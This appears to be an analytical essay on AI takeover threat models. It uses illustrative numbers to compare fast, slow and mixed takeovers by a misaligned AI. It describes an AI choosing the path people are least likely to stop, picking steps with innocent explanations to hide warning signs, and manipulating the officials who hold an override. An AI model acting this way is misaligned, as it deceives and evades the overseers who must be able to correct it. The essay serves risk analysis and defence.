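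Suppose a successful takeover is worth 1 to the AI, a failed attempt is worth 0, and carrying on peacefully is worth *a*. If the attempt would succeed with probability *p*, attacking is better than carrying on only when *p* is greater than *a*. An AI that gets 90% of what it wants from its present position therefore needs a better than 90% chance of success. Carlsmith makes the same point about people, most of whom could do more of what they want with a billion dollars. Few try to start a billion-dollar company, because the attempt is costly and usually fails.

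Failure could also make things harder for every later AI with similar goals, besides ending the AI's own existence. If people caught an AI secretly working towards a takeover, they could study how it came to do so and use the case to warn others. Carlsmith thinks AIs of roughly human ability might avoid any misbehaviour until they were extremely confident of not being caught, and might struggle to become that confident when people keep setting traps for them.

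People can try to make peace more attractive to AIs. Goldstein suggests giving them the right to own property and make contracts, so that they would lose profitable trade by going to war. Mohseni points out that an AI that cares nothing for people gains from trading with them only while it needs something they supply, and those gains shrink to nothing as it becomes able to do without them. Trade might therefore postpone an attack for years, then stop deterring it at about the time when people were least able to resist.

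Besides attacking or obeying, an AI could leave people's power to override it in place but make sure they never use it. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) treats that power as a continuing risk to any goal the AI regards as settled. The AI can reduce the risk by removing the people who hold the power, making itself indispensable, or influencing them so that they never use it. Its choice depends on how much each option would set back the other things it values. Influence can be a small setback even for an AI that cares about human welfare, because only a few people hold the override. If 1,000 officials could switch off an AI that serves 8 billion people, manipulating them would affect one person in 8 million.

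In terms of the waiting rule, such an AI spends its time lowering λ. The five-year case mostly describes an AI like this, which may never need to attack. Clark limits the argument to AIs that are sure of their goals and see no use in being corrected. An AI that is unsure what it should be doing may want people to keep the override, since they might use it to stop a mistake.

Finally, a takeover may come too late for the AI to care about. *Scheming AIs* describes an AI that wants gold coins over the next six months but couldn't escape for at least a year, so it has no reason to plan an escape. Developers have commercial reasons to build AIs that pursue longer projects, and Carlsmith expects many such AIs, but a goal of maximising profit over the next year is still very different from a goal with no time limit. Short horizons protect more against a slow takeover than a fast one, because an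 AI that cares only about the next six months would gain nothing from a five-year plan but could still gain from a three-week attack if it already had the means.

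## Comparing a three-week and a five-year takeover with numbers

An AI that could take over either quickly or slowly would have to work out which approach people are less likely to stop. Anyone judging a takeover scenario has to make the same comparison. The numbers below are invented for illustration because the real values are unknown. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree even about whether people would detect a misaligned AI before it held power.

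Suppose the three-week case leaves 3 signs. People notice half of them (v = 0.5) and recognise most of those as a threat (r = 0.6), because emptied accounts look nothing like progress. They have little time to organise (c = 0.2), but a response would usually work (e = 0.9). As each sign stops the takeover with chance v × r × c × e, this gives

0.5 × 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054

All three signs fail with chance 0.946³, or about 0.847, so people stop the fast takeover about 15% of the time.

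The five-year case leaves 20 signs. People notice half of these too, but they recognise only 15% of the ones they notice. They have more time to organise, so c is 0.5. The value of e falls evenly from 0.9 for the first sign to 0.1 for the last, as people come to depend on the AI. The first sign therefore stops the takeover with chance

0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.034

and the last with chance 0.5 × 0.15 × 0.5 × 0.1, or about 0.004. The chance that all 20 fail is

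0.966 × 0.968 × … × 0.996 ≈ 0.684

so people stop the slow takeover about 32% of the time. An average slow sign is worth only about a third as much as a fast one, but there are nearly seven times as many.

### Changing one input at a time

| What changes | Fast path | Slow path |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 15% | 32% |
| People notice a quarter of the signs on both paths, not half | 8% | 17% |
| The slow path leaves 10 signs, not 20 | 15% | 17% |
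| r on the slow path falls from 0.15 to 0.05 | 15% | 12% |
| r on the slow path rises to 0.6, as on the fast path | 15% | 79% |
| c on the fast path rises to 0.5, as on the slow path | 35% | 32% |
| e on the slow path stays at 0.9 throughout | 15% | 50% |
| The point of no return comes just after the tenth slow sign | 15% | 24% |

In most rows, the slow path is safer for people, but the fast path becomes safer if r falls on the slow path or c rises on the fast path. Emergency drills and written plans are meant to raise c on the fast path.

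The last row shows how much the early signs matter. The first ten slow signs alone are worth 24%, while the last ten would be worth only 10%, even though people notice and recognise both groups equally well.

We can estimate the value of r at which the two paths are equally dangerous by adding up the chances of the individual signs. On the fast path the sum is 3 × 0.054 = 0.162. On the slow path, where e averages 0.5, it is 20 × 0.5 × r × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5r. The sums match when r is about 0.065, and the full calculation gives 0.066. So in this example the slow path is safer if people correctly read more than about one in fifteen of the signs they notice.

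That break-even value depends on the other inputs. If c on the slow path were 0.25, people would have to read about 13% of the signs correctly to do as well as on the fast path. Someone who is sure that r is "low" still needs to know whether it is 3% or 15%, and that is hard to judge by intuition.

### When people misread all the signs together

The 32% figure depends on people judging each sign independently. Suppose instead that there is a 70% chance that everyone accepts one innocent explanation for all the signs, such as that the AI's firms are well run, and reads none of them correctly. In the other 30% of cases, people reject that explanation and read half of the signs correctly. The average r is still 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15.

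If people read half the signs correctly, they stop the takeover about 73% of the time. If they read none, they never stop it. The overall chance is

0.3 × 0.73 ≈ 0.22

so shared misreading reduces the result from 32% to 22% without changing the average of any input. The loss arises because people only have to stop the takeover once. When they are reading signs well, many of the correct readings are surplus, and these can't make up for the cases in which they read nothing.

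In the extreme version, people have a 15% chance of reading every sign correctly and an 85% chance of reading none correctly. The result for the slow path then falls to 14%, slightly below the fast path. The same change hardly affects the fast path, where a 60% chance of reading all three signs correctly and a 40% chance of reading none still gives about 15%, because few correct readings are redundant when there are only three signs.

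In *Dissolving AI Risk*, an entry in a contest for estimates of AI risk, Bates objects more generally that "means are misleading" when the inputs could be wrong by orders of magnitude. An estimate of a slow takeover should therefore give at least two values of r and the probability of each.

A shared misreading also gives people something specific to fix. *Every point of intervention*, an online essay on strategy, advises treating correlated failures as a sign of a deeper cause. If auditors, ministries and newspapers all accept the harmless story because they rely on the same AI for analysis, giving some of them a different source could stop it from taking hold. In this example, each 10-point rise in the chance that the story fails to take hold adds about 7 points to the chance of stopping the takeover.

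### Letting the AI choose

So far, the example has assigned the AI a path. If both paths are open and the AI knows the numbers, it takes the one on which people are less likely to stop it. With the original inputs, it picks the fast path, so people have a 15% chance of stopping it and the 32% figure no longer applies.

| r on the slow path | Chance of stopping the AI if only the slow path is open | Chance if both paths are open |
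|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 5% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 12% | 12% |
| 0.066 | 15% | 15% |
| 0.15 | 32% | 15% |
| 0.30 | 54% | 15% |

Getting better at reading the signs of a slow takeover helps until r reaches 0.066. Beyond that, the AI switches to the fast path, and further improvement doesn't help unless people also get better at stopping fast takeovers. Raising c on the fast path from 0.2 to 0.44 would raise the chance of stopping a takeover on that path to 32% also. If physical bottlenecks rule out a fast path, every improvement in r helps, so Steckler's argument about slow military procurement affects which precautions are worth taking.

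*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the same point about catastrophic AI risk in general. Blocking a step that one pathway needs makes that pathway less dangerous, but the effect on total risk remains largely unclear until someone has checked the alternative routes and the weaknesses they share.

There is some evidence that human attackers switch in this way. Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, analysed quarterly figures on international terrorism from 1968 to 1988. Metal detectors in airports reduced hijackings, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations increased. Fortifying embassies reduced sieges in the long run but also led to more assassinations. According to the University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources*, an earlier researcher had noticed only the fall in hijackings,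 but Enders found that other attacks had replaced them one for one.

Switching isn't inevitable, though. Criminologists have often found that guarding one target doesn't move the crime elsewhere, and sometimes unguarded targets nearby become safer too. A capable AI seems more likely to switch than a burglar, who may know only one method, because it could probably compare many. But it still needs a second path that works.

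Vigilance can also make an AI more willing to attack at all. In Saklakov's model, doubling the chance of shutdown from 1% to 2% per step raises the most reward a patient AI would give up to attack from about 48.75 units to about 65.4, because cooperation becomes less valuable while the attack works as well as before. Real vigilance would usually also make attacks less likely to succeed, which makes an AI less willing to try. If people raised the chance of stopping the AI to 32% on both paths, its best chance of success would drop from 85% to 68%, and an AI that could peacefully get three quarters of what it wants would no longer have a reason to attack.

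### What the choice of a slow path reveals

A capable AI would choose a slow path only if it expected people to explain away the warning signs. The average possible slow path is therefore a poor guide to the ones that would actually happen.

Suppose half of all societies are complacent and read only 3% of slow signs correctly, while the other half are alert and read 27% correctly. An analyst who can't tell which kind of society this is would use the average, 15%, and again estimate a 32% chance that people stop the slow takeover. The AI can tell, because it has watched how people respond to smaller incidents. It takes over slowly in a complacent society, where people would stop a slow takeover only 7% of the time. In an alert society they would stop it 50% of the time, so the AI takes the fast path and faces the usual 15% chance of being stopped.

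Every slow takeover in this example happens in a complacent society. People stop 7% of them, less than a quarter of the share the analyst predicted. Across both kinds of society, people's chance of stopping a takeover is about 11%, which is lower than the analyst's figure for either path because the AI knows which kind of society it faces and the analyst doesn't.

Researchers who study terrorism have run into this problem with a formula similar to the one used here, in which risk is threat times vulnerability times consequence. In *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, Cox (2008) criticised using it to decide how to protect American infrastructure. Cox's alternative, quoted in SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism*, is for the defender to predict the attacker's best response to each possible defence before choosing one.

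*How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of an attacker who can try plan A, which has a 30% chance of working, or plan B, which has a 60% chance. A successful attack kills a million people. The defender can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from both plans to 200,000. Plan B looks obviously better for the attacker, so a defender who treats the probabilities as fixed defends only against B.

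But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. There is a 60% chance that it would, in which case the attacker uses B. Otherwise, the attacker uses A. Defending only against B then saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting the defence saves 576,000. The defender's figures of 30% and 60% were correct, but they led to the wrong decision because the attacker would act on better information.

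Brown and Cox also point out that an attacker who waits for good conditions will succeed more often than an impatient one, so a success rate means little unless we know how patient the attacker is. An attacker may also read the defender's estimates and adapt to them. For example, if a government announces that it watches data centre purchases most closely, a misaligned AI can rent computing power instead.

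The computer scientist Yampolskiy, in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking*, expects a patient AI to choose the slow path. Since it could live indefinitely, it could spend decades making itself essential to power grids, finance and health care, until people could hardly resist. He notes that biologists and economists often treat patience as a mark of intelligence. But an intelligent AI would be patient only where waiting helps it, and with the original inputs here it would do better to act quickly. His prediction follows if people misread nearly all the signs, but whether they would is in dispute.

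The selection effect weakens if only the slow path was open to the AI, because we then learn nothing about r from seeing the AI take it. Even then, the AI can choose among slow steps, and it would prefer those with the best innocent explanations. So anyone who discovers a slow takeover should look for the explanation the AI was counting on, because it probably explains away other signs too.

### Long preparation and a short finish

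An AI could also prepare slowly and finish quickly. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* describes a covert preparation phase followed by an open one. In *What's an example of how ASI takeover could occur?*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also expects a superintelligence to stay covert until it is confident that a first strike would succeed. If the preparation leaves visible signs, the calculation needs separate inputs for each phase.

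Suppose four years of preparation leave six signs. The AI takes only the steps that are easiest to explain, so people read just 5% of them correctly. With v and c at 0.5 and e at 0.7, each sign has a chance of 0.00875, and all six fail about 95% of the time. The finish leaves three signs like those in the three-week case, except that the preparation has reduced e from 0.9 to 0.3. Each of these has a chance of 0.018, and all three also fail about 95% of the time. People therefore stop the takeover with chance

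1 − 0.949 × 0.947 ≈ 0.10

The mixed path leaves people with a 10% chance, which is worse than their chance on either the purely fast or the purely slow path, so an AI that could take any of the three would take the mixed one.

This works only if the preparation looks very innocent. If people read 15% of those six signs correctly, their chance rises to 19% and the AI would do better to skip the preparation. The two options are equal when people read about 11% of the signs correctly. Preparation can also backfire by giving people time to organise. If they are uneasy enough during those four years to raise c for the finish from 0.2 to 0.5, their chance is 17%, which is also higher than on the fast path.

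So the outcome of a scenario that ends suddenly may depend mostly on the years before the ending. The Hugging Face attack lasted three days, but OpenAI's best opportunities to prevent it came in the preceding weeks. Averaging the inputs over all nine signs would hide this, because a response could still work when the six quiet signs appear but probably couldn't by the time the three loud ones do.

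### AIs that misjudge their chances

A real AI might get these sums wrong. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025), Barkan, Black and Sourbut offered language models nine coding contracts in a row. A model could decline any contract. If it accepted, it earned $1 for success and lost $1 for failure. The researchers picked tasks so that each model had a 50% chance of being able to do the next one.

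Every model overestimated its chances of success, even after repeated failures. Some, including Anthropic's Claude Sonnet models, still learned to decline many more contracts and earned more as a result. The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates. In a separate experiment on longer programming tasks, the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026) found an even larger gap between estimated and actual success after agents had finished their tasks. Google's Gemini estimated its success rate at 77%, but the actual rate was 22%.

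The models were tested on coding tasks and are well behind today's best. Barkan and colleagues warn that calibration could improve quickly. But if a misaligned AI resembled those models, it would reason through the choice above using inaccurate probabilities.

It might then pick the wrong path. An AI that believes people will read 5% of slow signs correctly, when they will really read 15%, expects a 12% chance of being stopped and chooses the slow path. Its real chance of being stopped is 32%, so choosing the slow path by mistake has doubled people's chances of stopping it. If the AI is equally overconfident about both paths, its choice stays the same, but it may attack when it should have waited or cooperated. This makes it harder to deter, but also easier to defeat. Suppose it can get half of what it wants peacefully. It shouldn't attack with a 22% chance of success, but it will if it believes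 the chance is 77%.

People shouldn't count on facing only overconfident AIs in a long scenario. Such AIs tend to act early and get caught, so the AIs still hidden after several years would disproportionately be those that judge their chances well.

### Errors to look for in an estimate

In August 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver made a common mistake that Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. He listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave Trump a 50% chance of clearing each, and multiplied these to get about 2%. After Trump had cleared four, the same reasoning implied a 25% chance of clearing the other two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Clearing the early hurdles was evidence that Trump was stronger than Silver had assumed.

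Yudkowsky attributes such results to three errors. People fail to imagine how different the world would be if the earlier stages had gone well, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they prefer moderate probabilities, which multiply to almost zero if the list of stages is long enough.

The first error is easy to make when estimating v × r × c × e. A society that has recognised a slow takeover probably has better institutions than average, so c should be higher than for a random one. If c is 0.7 rather than 0.5, the figure for the slow path rises from 32% to 41%. The error makes people look too weak here, but it makes a takeover look too unlikely when applied to a list of everything an AI must achieve.

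Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that frozen bodies could be revived was one of those Yudkowsky criticized. Kaufman replied that he had used conditional probabilities and had left out other routes to revival because he thought them much less likely. He wanted more examples before anyone called the method a fallacy. A commenter added that the best forecasters in a large prediction project used the method all the time. Multiplying the probabilities is sound, but the inputs need to be checked.

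The opposite error is to overstate people's strength by counting one event several times. An analyst could count the purchase of a data centre three times, as a loan, a planning application and a power contract. If every slow sign were tripled this way and the other inputs stayed the same, the result would rise from 32% to 68%, although nothing in the world had changed.

The table applies these and other errors to the examples above.

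| Error | How it shows | Result with the error | Result without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating c without assuming that people have recognised the threat | c is the same as for a society picked at random | 32% | 41% |
| Counting one event as several signs | The result rises when the analyst splits a row of the list | 68% | 32% |
| Ignoring a harmless story that covers every sign | The estimate has only one value of r | 32% | 22% |
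| Counting signs after the point of no return | e never reaches zero, though the scenario has such a point after the tenth sign | 32% | 24% |
| Setting every input to about 0.5 | Only the number of signs affects the result | 72% slow, 18% fast | 32% slow, 15% fast |
| Fixing the path in advance | Better reading of slow signs always helps, even with a fast path open | 32% | 15% |
| Using an average r for a path the AI chose | Nothing explains why the AI chose it | 32% | 7% |
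| Leaving out mixed paths | The whole takeover has one set of inputs | 15% | 10% |
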